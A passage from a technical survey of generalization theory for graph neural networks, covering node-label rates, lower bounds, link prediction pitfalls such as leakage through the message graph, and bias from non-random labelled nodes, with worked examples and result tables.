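The scaling with π could probably also be improved. Chen and colleagues choose the size of the readout network based on the number of nodes, n, although only nπ of them have labels. With a smaller network sized for nπ, the same oracle inequality gives a rate of (nπ)^(−2α/(2α + t)), apart from r² and logarithms. When 2α/(2α + t) = 1/2, reducing π from 1 to 0.01 multiplies this bound by 10 instead of 100. If the number of labels stays at 140 while the graph grows, the published rate gets worse, but the new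 rate stays constant up to logarithms.

### How the predicted rates compare with experiments

Chen and colleagues first tested the rate on rings, with one feature per node and a rough φ for which the theory predicts an error proportional to n^(−1/2). The measured exponent was close to −1/2 when most nodes had labels, but about −0.95 when only 1% did. They suggest that imperfect training matters more when labels are scarce. Consistent with this, the error stayed roughly flat below about 100 labels and then fell.

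For fixed n, the theorem predicts an error proportional to 1/π. This roughly held in experiments on small graphs, but with 3,200 nodes the error grew only like (1/π)^0.67. Chen and colleagues attribute the slower growth to parts of the error that don't depend on π. The measured exponent of 0.67 also lies between the published exponent of 1 and the 1/2 that a smaller readout network would give.

The evidence that larger receptive fields increase error is mixed. On random graphs with hubs, a GNN that sums over neighbours had a much larger error when the largest degree was higher, as the factor r² suggests. Averaging over neighbours greatly reduced this effect. In another test, a GCN's error was similar on four types of random graph with the same average degree, although one type has hubs and therefore much larger receptive fields. This suggests that r² overstates how much hubs increase the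 error of models that average, although Chen and colleagues read the result as support for the theory.

### What a lower bound rules out

These results all give upper bounds on the error, or its exact value, for particular methods. A minimax lower bound, like the earlier one for classes of fixed VC dimension, applies to every learning algorithm, so no theorem can guarantee a smaller error for the whole class of problems. A smaller error may still be possible on a particular graph, or on every graph that satisfies some further condition.

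Ghasemi and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *Minimax Sample Complexity of Graph Neural Networks*, find that ReLU GNNs on arbitrary graphs have a worst-case error of order √(ln d / n), where n is the sample size and d is the input dimension. Golestaneh, Taheri and Lederer (2025), in *How many samples are needed to train a deep neural network?*, found the same 1/√n dependence for ReLU networks without a graph. For transductive node prediction, Ghasemi and Pishro-Nik prove a lower bound of order d/ln n under a "spectral–homophily condition", which combines strong homophily with limits on how well connected the graph is.

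The second bound is stronger because it implies a larger error. With d fixed, quadrupling the sample size halves √(ln d / n), but halving d/ln n requires squaring the sample size, for example from 1,000 to a million. This may be because, in a graph with bottlenecks, a new label mostly duplicates the information in nearby labels that are already known.

The lower bound must concern a different task or measure of error from the first rate, because adding a condition makes a class of problems smaller and so can't make the worst case worse. It also can't apply to the excess risk of a class with fixed VC dimension under a bounded loss and a uniformly random split into large training and test sets, because the upper bounds for that case shrink at least as fast as 1/√m, up to logarithms. For a loss between 0 and 1, the hidden constant would also have to be tiny, since d/ln n is 290 when d = 1,433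 and n = 140.

Ghasemi and Pishro-Nik report that three large benchmarks (a citation network and samples from an Amazon product network and Reddit) satisfy their condition, and that the errors fall at a rate consistent with d/ln n. On synthetic data built to represent the worst case, the error followed √(ln d / n). Such fits are hard to interpret because slow rates look alike over a limited range. For example, 1/ln n and n^(−0.115) both fall by 36% between 1,000 and 50,000 samples. A lower bound also does not establish whether a given GNN attains it, so the agreement is evidence about these GNNs and graphs rather than a test of the theorem.

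### Guarantees for trained non-linear networks

Some trained GNNs other than linear GCNs have statistical guarantees, including under random graph models. In their 2026 review, Ayday and colleagues write that none do, in a passage about random graph models.

Chen and colleagues' theorem covers a non-linear predictor, but it is only a partial counterexample because the averaging layers are linear and the rate applies to the network with the lowest possible training loss. The theorem does not determine Δ for a network trained by gradient descent, and a companion lower bound shows that the error must be large if Δ is large.

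Two earlier papers analyse the training process. In *Fast Learning of Graph Neural Networks with Guaranteed Generalizability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020) study a GNN with one hidden layer. They assume independent Gaussian features and labels generated by a network of the same form with unknown weights. Their algorithm first estimates those weights from averages of products of the labels and features, then improves the estimate by gradient descent with momentum. It converges to the true weights for regression with ReLU, so the test error goes to zero, and it comes close to them for classification.

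The number of labels required grows in proportion to the number of weights. *Non-Convex Optimizations for Machine Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2023) adds that this is the best possible order in the number of features, and that graphs with higher degrees need more labels because each label depends on more neighbours. The first layer of Kipf and Welling's Cora model alone has 22,928 weights, so even one label per weight would require more labels than the graph has nodes.

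The second analysis, *Joint Edge-Model Sparse Learning is Provably Efficient for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), is closer to ordinary practice because it uses stochastic gradient descent from random initial weights. The GNN has one hidden layer with ReLU and takes the maximum over neighbours instead of the average. Each node's features are a noisy copy of one of L patterns. One pattern marks the positive class, another the negative class, and the rest are irrelevant. Every node either carries its class's pattern or has a neighbour that does, and no node is near both class patterns.

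During training, the network reads k randomly sampled neighbours per node, and with probability at least s these include a node with a class pattern. With little noise, a wide hidden layer and no pruning of neurons, the network reaches zero test error with high probability once the number of labels is of order

L² (1 + k²) / s²,

apart from a logarithm. For L = 10 and four neighbours, all of which the network reads, this is 1,700 times an unknown constant. The proof shows that some hidden units start out slightly closer to a class pattern than to any other, and that training strengthens them much faster than it strengthens the rest.

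The paper concludes that sampling fewer neighbours reduces the number of labels needed. Its formula supports this only if the sampling favours informative nodes. With uniform sampling from four neighbours, s may be as low as k/4, so sampling one neighbour instead of all four can raise (1 + k²)/s² from 17 to 32. If the one sampled neighbour always carries a class pattern, the value falls to 2. In simulations with 10,000 nodes, the number of labels needed for zero test error grew in proportion to 1/s², as predicted.

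Both analyses contradict the review's statement if it is taken literally, since they give error guarantees for trained non-linear GNNs. These guarantees assume that the network can represent a perfect predictor. *On the Interplay between Graph Structure and Learning Algorithms in Graph Neural Networks* notes that most studies of GNN training similarly assume labels without noise. Zero error is not realistic on Cora, where papers with similar words and citations can have different topics.

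Shi and colleagues give the exact error of a trained linear GNN on a block model, but none of these results does the same for a non-linear GNN. Ayday and colleagues call the non-linear case the central open problem for sparse graphs with few labels. Solving it would show whether GNNs match the best known statistical methods for finding groups in such graphs.

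## Predicting links

In link prediction, each item is a pair of nodes, and its label is whether they are linked. In this section, n is the number of nodes and N = n(n − 1)/2 = m + u is the number of pairs. Cora's 2,708 papers form 3,665,278 pairs, of which about 5,300 are linked, counting repeated or mutual citations between two papers as one link.

Cora has millions of labelled pairs of papers, but the pairs overlap, so they can't be assumed to be independent. Each paper belongs to 2,707 pairs, and at most 1,354 pairs can be chosen without using a paper twice.

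### What a pair is worth

*On Graph Reconstruction via Empirical Risk Minimization* (Papa, Bellet and Clémençon, 2016) studies a model in which the nodes' features are drawn independently from one distribution. Two nodes with features X₁ and X₂ are linked with probability η(X₁, X₂). A rule g takes the two feature vectors and predicts whether the nodes are linked. Its error R(g) is the probability of a wrong prediction on a fresh pair, and its training error is the fraction of the N pairs in the training graph that it predicts wrongly.

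Suppose one paper in ten contains an unusual word, and a fixed rule is wrong about a pair exactly when at least one of the two papers contains it. The true error is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. For a graph of Cora's size, the training error has a standard deviation of 0.010 around this value. If the graph's 3.7 million pairs were independent, the standard deviation would be 0.0002. The training error on this graph is therefore only about as precise an estimate of the true error as one from 1,400 independent pairs.

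An average over all pairs of nodes in a sample is close to a U-statistic, and Hoeffding's method for U-statistics works here too. If the number of nodes n is even, the pairs can be divided into n − 1 rounds of n/2 pairs, as in a round-robin tournament, so that no node appears twice in a round. The pairs within a round then have independent losses, so the colouring argument for dependent nodes applies with n − 1 colours. Hoeffding's bound therefore holds with n/2 in place of the number of pairs. For a graph the size of Cora, the added term is 0.033 at 95% confidence. Wrongly treating the 3.7 million pairs as independent would give 0.0006.

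### A fast rate that sparse graphs cancel

Biau and Bleakley used this averaging in 2006 to bound the excess risk of a trained rule at order 1/√n. Papa and colleagues improved the rate to (log n)/n. Let R* be the lowest error that any rule can achieve, and let ĝ minimise the training error over a class of VC dimension V. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(ĝ) − R* ≤ 2 (min R(g) − R*) + C V ln(n/δ)/n,

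where the minimum is over the class and C is an unspecified constant.

Fast rates for single items usually require a condition on the noise, but fast rates for pairs don't. Given two nodes' features, the best rule picks the more likely answer, so any other rule g has an expected extra loss between 0 and 1. The average of this extra loss over the second node, h(X₁), also lies between 0 and 1, and its mean is the excess risk Λ = R(g) − R*. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance no larger than its mean, so the variance of h(X₁) is at most Λ, whatever the noise.

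The estimate of Λ from n nodes therefore has a standard deviation of at most about 2√(Λ/n), plus terms of order 1/n. If training picks a rule that looks no worse than the best one, Λ is probably not much larger than 2√(Λ/n), so Λ is of order 1/n. The randomness of individual links adds little because it averages out over roughly n²/2 of them. This averaging requires the links to be independent once the features are known, which fails if, for example, a paper attracts more citations than its words would suggest.

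The factor 2 matters when even the best rule in the class has a risk well above R*. If the gap is 0.05, the theorem allows an excess risk of 0.10, however large the graph is.

Sparse graphs are a worse problem. With C = 1, V = 10 and δ = 0.05, the theorem's last term is 0.040 for a graph of Cora's size. But a rule that never predicts a link is wrong about only 5,300 of 3.7 million pairs, an error of 0.0014. Adding nodes doesn't help if the average degree stays at Cora's 3.9, because that rule's error is then 3.9/(n − 1), which also shrinks like 1/n, and the theorem's last term stays at least 28 times as large. The fast rate is informative for dense graphs, where a fixed share of pairs is linked.

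Papa and colleagues state that their results extend to losses that weight some errors more heavily than others. To give Cora's links and non-links equal total weight, a missed link would have to count about 690 times as much as a false alarm. On sparse graphs this ratio grows with n, so reweighting does not improve a bound proportional to the largest loss.

### Training on a sample of pairs

Summing the loss over all pairs is impractical for large graphs, so Papa and colleagues also analyse training on B pairs drawn at random with replacement. The last term becomes C V ln(n/δ)(1/n + 1/√B). Keeping the fast 1/n rate requires about n² sampled pairs, while n pairs are enough for a rate of 1/√n.

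The test used an artificial graph with a million nodes and 100 features per node, where about 20% of pairs are linked and 5% of the labels are flipped as noise. The rule predicted a link when a learned distance between two nodes' feature vectors fell below a threshold.

| Sampled pairs B | Test error | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.227 | 21 |
| 100,000 | 0.154 | 398 |
| 1 million | 0.128 | 5,705 |
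| 5 million | 0.119 | 20,815 |
| 10 million | 0.116 | 42,574 |

The result in the first row is about as good as never predicting a link. Increasing B to n gives most of the improvement. Doubling the sample from 5 to 10 million pairs takes twice as long and gains only 2%. Sampling pairs directly is better than sampling nodes and keeping all the pairs among them, because 1,000 nodes give 499,500 pairs, of which at most 500 are disjoint.

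Whether pairs can be treated as independent depends on how they are sampled. *Tight and fast generalization error bound of graph embedding in metric space* (2023) proves a fast rate for models that place nodes in a space and judge each pair by the distance between them, assuming independent labelled pairs. This assumption holds when pairs are drawn with replacement from one fixed graph, in which case the guarantee concerns the average over that graph's pairs, but it fails when the data consist of all pairs among a sample of nodes.

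### Hiding a link changes the input

None of these rules uses message passing; they take only two feature vectors as input. A GNN also uses the graph's links, which are the labels in link prediction.

The transductive theorems require the list of losses to be fixed once the weights are given. Node labels meet this requirement because hiding a label does not change the graph. But an experimenter who hides a link normally also removes it from the adjacency matrix, which changes the vectors of both endpoints and of nearby nodes.

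In a graph of four papers, papers 1, 2 and 3 all cite each other and paper 4 has no links, so three of the six pairs are linked. The model is a one-layer GCN with S = A + I, a one-hot feature for each paper, and W fixed at the identity matrix. Each paper's vector then has a 1 for the paper itself and for each visible neighbour, and 0s elsewhere. The score of a pair is the dot product of its two vectors, which counts the positions where both have a 1. The model predicts a link if the score is at least 2.

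Two papers with a visible link share at least two marks, their own. If the link is hidden, they share at most one, from the third paper. So the model is right about every visible link and wrong about every hidden one. It is always right about paper 4. There are 20 ways to reveal three of the six pairs:

| Links among the revealed pairs | Number of splits | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
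| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The average training error is 0 and the average test error is 0.5. If the list of losses were fixed, these averages would have to be equal. Overfitting doesn't explain the difference, because nothing was trained here.

The failure persists as the collection grows. Suppose a collection has 1,000 links, no two of which share a node, and 1,000 random non-links, and that a random half of these pairs are labelled. The same model has a training error of 0 and a test error of about 0.5. For a fixed predictor, the bound for random splits would put the gap between training and test error below 0.061.

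One could instead hide each training link from the model only while the model predicts it. This removes the worst of the leak, but training and test errors can still differ, even if the score is replaced by a rule that never uses the pair's own link. One such rule predicts a link when two papers have a visible common neighbour. For papers 1 and 2, it needs both of their links to paper 3 to be visible. If the pair itself is among the three revealed, only two other pairs are revealed, and both links are visible with probability 1/10. If the pair is hidden, three others are revealed, and the probability is 3/10. The average training error is 0.45 and the average test error is 0.35, so the test pairs are now easier. In a large graph this difference in averages is tiny, but the losses still depend on the split, and a proof has to bound how much they vary.

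### Fix the message graph first

Separating the links that the model takes as input from the pairs that it must label fixes the problem. The first step is to choose the message graph, by any method that finishes before the target labels are drawn. The second is to remove its links from the collection and split the remaining pairs at random into training and test targets. Given the message graph, each setting of the weights has a fixed list of losses over the targets, so every earlier transductive bound for a fixed collection applies.

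In the four-paper case, if the message graph contains only the link between papers 1 and 2, the GCN is wrong about the pairs 1–3 and 2–3 and right about the other three, whichever pairs are labelled. Both average errors are therefore 0.4.

Splitting the links between the message graph and the targets leaves less data for each. If 80% of Cora's links go into the message graph, about 1,060 are left as targets. With an equal number of sampled non-links and a random half of the targets labelled, the two-sided bound for a fixed predictor is 0.059. The guarantee also covers only predictions made without the target links in the message graph. Adding them later usually helps prediction, but it changes the input, so the guarantee no longer applies.

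The labels can also be wrong. A citation database records only links, so a missing entry may be a true non-link or a link that nobody recorded. The theorems take the labels as given, so in practice they bound the error in predicting recorded links, which may differ from the error in predicting true links.

Published bounds for link prediction don't always make this separation. *RAG-GNN* (2026), which combines a GNN with retrieved knowledge for precision medicine, states a bound whose probability is over the random selection of training links. Its main term is of order √(B² d ln(n/δ)/m₊), where B limits the size of the weights, d is the length of the node vectors and m₊ is the number of training links. The proof is a two-sentence sketch based on Rademacher complexity. It has no step for links that share endpoints or for inputs that change with the selection, so I would not rely on the bound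 as a guarantee.

### Knowledge graphs

In a knowledge graph, every link has a type. A fact is a triplet of head, relation and tail, such as (Washington DC, Capital Of, USA), and the task is to decide whether a new triplet is true. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Knowledge Graph Representation Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Whang, 2024) gave the first PAC-Bayes bounds for this problem. Its framework covers at least 15 existing models. In this framework, an encoder passes messages along each relation separately, and a decoder scores the triplet by either the distance between the head and tail vectors after a relation-specific shift or a weighted product of the two vectors.

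In this transductive setting, the training triplets are sampled without replacement from a fixed set of true and false triplets. The encoder's matrices are built from the true triplets in that sample, so its inputs change with the split, as in the four-paper case. Lee and colleagues extend the transductive PAC-Bayes bound of Bégin and colleagues, which assumes that the losses are fixed for given weights. The extension therefore needs a separate argument for the encoder's changing inputs.

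Models without an encoder avoid the problem. RotatE and ANALOGY, two older methods in the framework, learn vectors for entities and relations directly and pass no messages. Hiding a triplet therefore removes only a label, so the fixed-list premise holds for them.

Lee and colleagues use their bounds mainly to explain design choices, such as sharing parameters between relations and normalising weights, and report that errors measured on three real knowledge graphs vary with the factors in the bounds. Vasileiou and colleagues object that the analysis covers only a margin loss, leaves out the more expressive link models and ignores the structure of the graph. Another possible objection is that the error is averaged over whichever false triplets are in the set, so adding easy ones lowers it without improving the model.

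### Links as missing matrix entries

One can also treat link prediction as matrix completion. The known pairs are entries in an n × n table, and the model predicts the rest. In an arbitrary table, the known entries don't determine the missing ones, so matrix completion assumes that the table is close to a low-rank one. For example, if links depended only on Cora's seven topics, the table of link probabilities would have rank at most 7.

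The trace norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values, and for a symmetric matrix this is the sum of the absolute eigenvalues. It serves as a smoother version of rank: a table of +1s and −1s with rank r has trace norm at most n√r. A bound follows from the transductive Rademacher complexity of El-Yaniv and Pechyony. Let the class contain all symmetric score matrices M with trace norm at most t, and put the random signs σ_ij in a symmetric matrix as well. The sum of σ_ij M_ij over all pairs is then at most t/2 times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the sign matrix. Each sign is nonzero with probability 2mu/N², and unless the signs are very sparse, this eigenvalue is about 2√(2nmu)/N. Multiplying by 1/m + 1/u = N/(mu) gives

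Rad ≈ t √( 2n/(mu) ).

For t = n√r and few labels, the complexity is about 2√(rn/m), so it is small only when the number of labelled pairs, m, is well above r times the number of nodes, n. On Cora with r = 7, a complexity of 0.5 requires about 334,000 labelled pairs, or 9% of all pairs.

The bound holds for all matrices in the class at once, and the class is fixed before the draw. The learner can therefore compute its matrix from the visible links in any way, including message passing, as long as the matrix has trace norm at most t and the training and test errors are both measured on it. If a GNN scores pairs by the dot product of node vectors of length at most b, its score matrix has trace norm at most nb², so the bound covers it even if its message graph changes with the split. For b = 1 and half of Cora's pairs labelled, Rad is 0.11. At a margin of γ = 0.5, it contributes 0.22 to the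 bound on the test error.

That bound is not vacuous, but a predictor that never predicts a link has an error of only 0.0014. The bound also relies on the demanding assumption that the labelled pairs are a uniform random sample of all pairs. On Cora, such a sample of 334,000 pairs would contain only about 480 links. Real records don't fit this assumption, because they consist almost entirely of links and cover some nodes far more thoroughly than others.

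### What balanced test sets hide

Because links are so rare, experimenters usually test on equal numbers of links and sampled non-links. Suppose that a model finds 95% of the links (its recall) and raises a false alarm on 5% of the non-links. Its precision is the share of predicted links that are real:

| Pairs to classify | Links | Non-links | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 500 | 500 | 95% |
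| All pairs in Cora | 5,300 | 3.66 million | 2.7% |
| A hidden tenth of the links, with all non-links | 530 | 3.66 million | 0.3% |

In the second row, the model finds 5,035 links and raises 183,000 false alarms. The third row is closer to actual use, because nobody needs to predict links that are already known.

The same shift affects probabilities. If a model trained on balanced data gives a pair a well-calibrated 95% probability of being a link, the odds of a link are 19 to 1 in that data. Among all of Cora's pairs, non-links are about 690 times as common as links, so the odds fall to about 19 to 690, and the probability is again 2.7%.

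A guarantee for the balanced error does not rule this out. To reach 50% precision at 95% recall, the false-alarm rate has to be below 0.14%, and small test sets cannot establish that. If a finished model makes no mistakes on 500 random non-links, its false-alarm rate is below 0.6% with 95% confidence, which is still compatible with a precision of 19%. Guaranteeing 50% precision takes about 2,200 non-links without a false alarm, assuming the recall is 95%. Non-links are easy to sample, so it makes sense to bound the two error rates separately, use many more non-links than links, and combine the results with the true proportions of links and non-links.

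Random non-links are also mostly easy to classify. If every paper had four neighbours, each would have no link to 2,703 others, of which at most 12 would be two steps away. Only about two of 500 random non-links would then be between papers with a common neighbour. The test would therefore barely cover pairs that are close in the graph but not linked, which are the ones a recommender is most likely to get wrong.

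### Models that look at the pair

The simplest link models compute a vector for each node and then combine two of them. This can lose information about how the nodes are related. For example, if six papers, a to f, have identical features and are linked in a ring, a GNN gives them all the same vector because their surroundings are identical. Papers a and c have a common neighbour, b, while a and d have none. Any model that combines separately computed vectors gives both pairs the same score, although counting common neighbours would distinguish them. Distinct features make such ties rarer, but each node's vector is still computed without taking the other node into account.

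Vasileiou and colleagues describe three ways to bring the pair into the computation:

- SEAL cuts out the part of the graph within a few steps of either node, labels every node in it with its distances to the two targets, and runs a GNN on the result. For the pair a, c, the label of b is (1, 1). For a, d, no node has that label.
- Conditional message passing marks one node of the pair as the source and computes the other nodes' vectors relative to it.
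- Neural common neighbours (NCN) runs an ordinary GNN once on the whole graph. It multiplies the two node vectors entry by entry and appends the sum of their common neighbours' vectors. In the ring, this sum is the vector of b for a, c and zero for a, d.

NCN scales better, since SEAL needs a new labelled subgraph for every candidate pair.

These models make it more important to separate the links used for message passing from the target links. If a target link stayed in SEAL's subgraph, its two endpoints would be at distance 1 from each other, and the node labels would reveal that a training link exists, which they never do for hidden links.

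The covering-number theorems of Vasileiou and colleagues extend to link prediction for all three kinds of model. Each item is then a graph and a pair of nodes, so the message graph is part of the fixed input. The transductive theorem therefore applies to the repaired protocol, but not when the message graph changes with the split.

Pairs also need more cells. If nodes have ten kinds of computation tree, there are 55 kinds of unordered pair. With two labels, that makes 110 cells, compared with 20 for single nodes. In the simpler version of the bound derived earlier for one fixed graph, with many more unlabelled than labelled items, reducing a term to 0.1 then takes about 4,000 labelled items instead of 840. That count is for models that combine two node vectors. SEAL compares whole sets of trees and needs more. Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds require especially heavy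 computation for links.

Their proof for entry-by-entry products contains a small error. If entries are at most b, it gives √(2b) as the largest factor by which the product can amplify changes in the vectors. The correct factor is b, which is larger when b exceeds 2. The theorem still holds with the larger constant.

### A link experiment from 2026

There is still little theory about link prediction. In their 2026 review, Ayday and colleagues introduce link prediction as one of the main problems on a single graph, but then discuss only node prediction.

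*Transductive Generalization for GNNs via Optimal Transport* includes a link prediction experiment. It uses the same 18 combinations of GNN depth and classifier depth as the node experiments, but the classifier takes the concatenated vectors of a pair of nodes as input. The training set contained 30% of the observed links and the test set the other 70%, with non-links sampled uniformly. The table gives the rank correlation between the measured gap and the transport bound, which is estimated without test labels.

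| Architecture | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| GCNII | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| GAT | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

All twelve correlations are positive, and seven are above 0.7. They vary less than the correlations for node prediction, but all three graphs are citation networks, and the harder heterophilic graphs are missing. The link experiment tests no competing bound, so a simple trend with depth might rank the models equally well.

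How the numbers relate to the theorem depends on which links the encoder reads. If it reads all observed links, its input contains the test answers. If it reads only the 30% used for training, its inputs change with the split and the fixed-list premise fails, in addition to the gaps in the proof for trained encoders. Using a separate message graph would at least remove this problem. Repeating the measurement with realistic proportions of non-links would also be useful, because a bound that ranks models correctly on sampled non-links may rank them differently when false alarms dominate.

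## When labelled nodes or training graphs are not a random sample

Most of the bounds so far assume that the labelled nodes are a uniformly random subset of the graph, or that test graphs come from the same distribution as the training graphs. In practice, both assumptions often fail. *Shift-Robust GNNs* (Zhu, Ponomareva and colleagues, 2021) describes labels that come from fixed heuristics, from analysts who pick cases by hand, or from sources that lag behind the data. In spam detection, often fewer than one node in a hundred is abusive, so a uniform sample would contain very few abusers. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues, 2023) adds that people tend to label popular web pages first, and that a crawler explores a social network by moving from friend to friend, so the labels cluster around its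 starting point.

### A region without labels

Suppose a graph has 1,000 papers on neuroscience or genetics, split into two regions of 500 with no links between them. In region A, neuroscience papers contain the word "neuron" and genetics papers contain the word "genome". In region B, the corresponding words are "cortex" and "enzyme". Each word occurs in 250 papers. The learner assigns each word the topic of the labelled papers that contain it, and assigns neuroscience to any word that appears in no labelled paper.

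A uniform draw of 100 labels almost certainly covers all four words, so the training and test errors are both 0. With only 16 possible rules, the union bound guarantees with 95% confidence that the test error exceeds the training error by at most 0.19.

If all 100 labels come from region A, the training error is still 0, but the learner misclassifies all 250 "enzyme" papers, 28% of the 900 unlabelled ones. Averaging over neighbours would not help, because papers in B have neighbours only in B.

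Measured losses on real graphs are of a similar size. Zhu and colleagues built localised training sets by picking random seed nodes and adding nearby nodes with the same label. On Cora, a GCN trained on such a set classified 67.6% of the test papers correctly, compared with 80.8% when the training nodes were drawn uniformly. Both models were tested on the same papers, so the difference comes from the choice of training nodes.

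Bazhenov and colleagues instead ranked all nodes by a structural property and trained on 30% of them, all from the top half. They then compared accuracy on other nodes from that half with accuracy on the bottom 40%. The table gives the drop in accuracy over eight graphs.

| Nodes labelled first | Average drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular (by PageRank) | 4.4% | 10.0% |
| Closest to one central node | 13.6% | 30.9% |
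| Most links among their neighbours | 5.5% | 17.1% |

Part of these drops may occur because the bottom nodes are harder to classify, whichever nodes are labelled. A GNN has little to average when a node has only one link.

### Reweighting by selection probability

If node i receives a label with known probability π_i, one can correct the bias by giving its loss ℓ_i the weight 1/π_i. The estimate of the average loss over all n nodes is

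(1/n) Σ ℓ_i / π_i, summed over the labelled nodes.

Node i enters the sum with probability π_i, so it contributes ℓ_i/n on average. For a fixed predictor, the expected value of the sum therefore equals R_n.

Weighting can increase the variance of the error estimate. If nodes receive labels independently, the variance of the weighted estimate is (1/n²) Σ ℓ_i² (1 − π_i)/π_i, summed over all nodes. For example, the rule that is wrong about the "enzyme" papers has R_n = 0.25. If papers in A have a 19% chance of a label and papers in B a 1% chance, there are 100 labels on average, five of them in B. The unweighted training error is then typically about 0.025, a tenth of the true value. The weighted estimate is right on average, but its standard deviation is 0.16, compared with 0.05 if every paper had a 10% chance of a label. In 8% of draws, no "enzyme" paper gets a label and the weighted estimate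 is 0.

If papers in B have no chance of being labelled, no weighting can work. If the two topics were swapped throughout B, any learner would see the same data and make the same predictions. Its error rates on B before and after the swap would therefore add up to 100%, so at least one of them must be 50% or more. Only an assumption that connects the labels in B to those in A can rule this out.

In practice the probabilities are usually unknown too. Zhu and colleagues estimate weights by kernel mean matching, which brings the weighted average of the labelled nodes' diffusion vectors (the inputs that describe their position in the graph) close to the average for a random sample of nodes. They bound the weights from below and above so that a few nodes cannot dominate, which limits the variance but leaves some bias. They also add a penalty on differences between the learned vectors of labelled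 and randomly chosen nodes. The method assumes that nodes with the same learned vector have the same label probabilities in both groups. This assumption fails if analysts label accounts because they already suspect them.

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. APPNP, as before, spreads predictions over the graph with fixed coefficients.

| Model and labels | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
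|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, uniform labels | 80.8 | 70.3 | 79.8 |
| GCN, localised labels | 67.6 | 62.7 | 60.6 |
| GCN, localised, with penalty | 69.6 | 64.7 | 67.0 |
| APPNP, localised labels | 71.3 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| APPNP, localised, with weights | 72.0 | 66.1 | 66.4 |
| APPNP, localised, with both | 73.5 | 67.1 | 71.3 |

Zhu and colleagues report that their method removes at least 40% of the damage. That figure compares the last row with the ordinary GCN, so it includes the benefit of switching to APPNP. Adding the penalty to the GCN removes 15% of the damage on Cora, 26% on Citeseer and 33% on PubMed. No theorem guarantees a similar improvement on another graph.

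The weights leave each topic's share of the training set unchanged, so they do not correct for topics with too many or too few labels. *UPL* (2025) proves a transductive bound for that kind of imbalance, and the bound depends on the largest degree within each class. The theorem still assumes a random training set, so it does not cover labels gathered in one region.

### Error by distance from the labelled nodes

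When the labelled nodes are chosen arbitrarily, a guarantee needs a source of randomness other than their selection. In *Subgroup Generalization and Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, Ma, Deng and Mei (2021) fix the graph, the features and the set of labelled nodes, and treat the labels as random. Labels are drawn independently, with probabilities that depend only on each node's aggregated features, which are computed by a fixed averaging over its neighbourhood. The classifier is a ReLU network with L layers and maximum width b, applied to those aggregated features.

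For any subgroup V of unlabelled nodes, let ε be the distance in aggregated features from a node in V to its nearest labelled node, taking the worst node in V. Let R_V be the expected error on V. With probability at least 1 − δ over the labels, for large enough m,

R_V ≤ R_m^γ + O( cKε + b w ε^(2/L) / ((γ/8)^(2/L) m^α) + 1/m^(1−2α) + (1/m^(2α)) ln( L C (2B)^(1/L) / (γ^(1/L) δ) ) ).

Here K is the number of topics, w is the sum of the squared weights, C limits the norm of each weight matrix, B is the largest length of an aggregated feature vector, and α is a constant between 0 and 1/4. The theorem has four assumptions:

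- The probability of each topic changes by at most c per unit of distance between aggregated features.
- Every labelled node has the same number of nodes of V within distance ε, and no node of V is within ε of two labelled nodes.
- For networks with random weights, when those weights are large, the expected loss on V rarely exceeds the loss on the labelled nodes by more than m^(−α) + cKε.
- B and C do not grow with m.

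The first term comes from pairing each node in V with a nearby labelled node. If the network's weights are small enough, its scores for the two nodes differ by at most γ/8, so a mistake on one implies a mistake or a small margin on the other. The label probabilities differ by at most cε for each of K topics, which adds at most cKε to the expected loss. This argument fails when the weights are large, and the inequality needed there is taken as the third assumption.

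In the five-paper example, suppose a and e are labelled and V contains b and d. After one round of plain averaging, b is at distance 0 from a, and d is at distance 0.33 from e, so ε = 0.33. If papers at a's position are always about "neuron" and papers at e's position are always about "genome", c is at least 0.83, and cKε is at least 0.55. Labelling more nodes reduces this term only if the newly labelled nodes are closer to V. The second term shrinks as m grows, but halving it takes more than 16 times as many labels.

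The second assumption is strict because it implies that the size of V is a multiple of the number of labelled nodes. Ma and colleagues' experiment on Cora has 140 labelled papers and subgroups of 200, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. They note that it would be enough to assume that most nodes in V have close labelled representatives in similar proportions, but they do not prove this weaker version.

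Experiments still largely supported the prediction that accuracy falls with distance from the labelled nodes. Ma and colleagues drew 20 labelled nodes per topic uniformly, sorted 1,000 test nodes by distance from the nearest labelled node, and divided them into five equal groups. Mean accuracy over 40 trials fell from the nearest group to the farthest for a GCN, GAT, SGC and APPNP on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, except for APPNP on Cora. The trend was similar when they measured distance as the number of links to the nearest labelled node.

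Degree, PageRank and two other measures of centrality gave no clear trend. Bazhenov and colleagues did find losses when popular nodes were labelled first, and the results may differ because the two experiments labelled different nodes. Unpopular nodes are likely to be far from any labelled node if only popular nodes have labels, but they can still be close to one if the labelled nodes are chosen uniformly at random.

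An ordinary network that ignores the links also did worse on distant groups, probably because linked papers use similar words. When Ma and colleagues added independent noise to the features, the ordinary network no longer showed this trend on Cora and Pubmed, but the four GNNs still did. In another test, they chose highly central training nodes for one topic and peripheral ones for the rest. The GNNs then wrongly assigned many more papers to the topic with central training nodes, and this effect was much stronger than in the ordinary network.

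### Splits by date

Splitting nodes by date causes several of these problems at once. A model trained on older papers, which tend to have more citations, learns mostly from popular nodes. *GraphLand* (Bazhenov, Platonov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) tested models on 14 industrial datasets and found that changes over time can strongly affect GNNs' performance. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) uses an especially wide gap on a citation network, training on papers from 2010 or earlier and testing on papers from 2017 or later.

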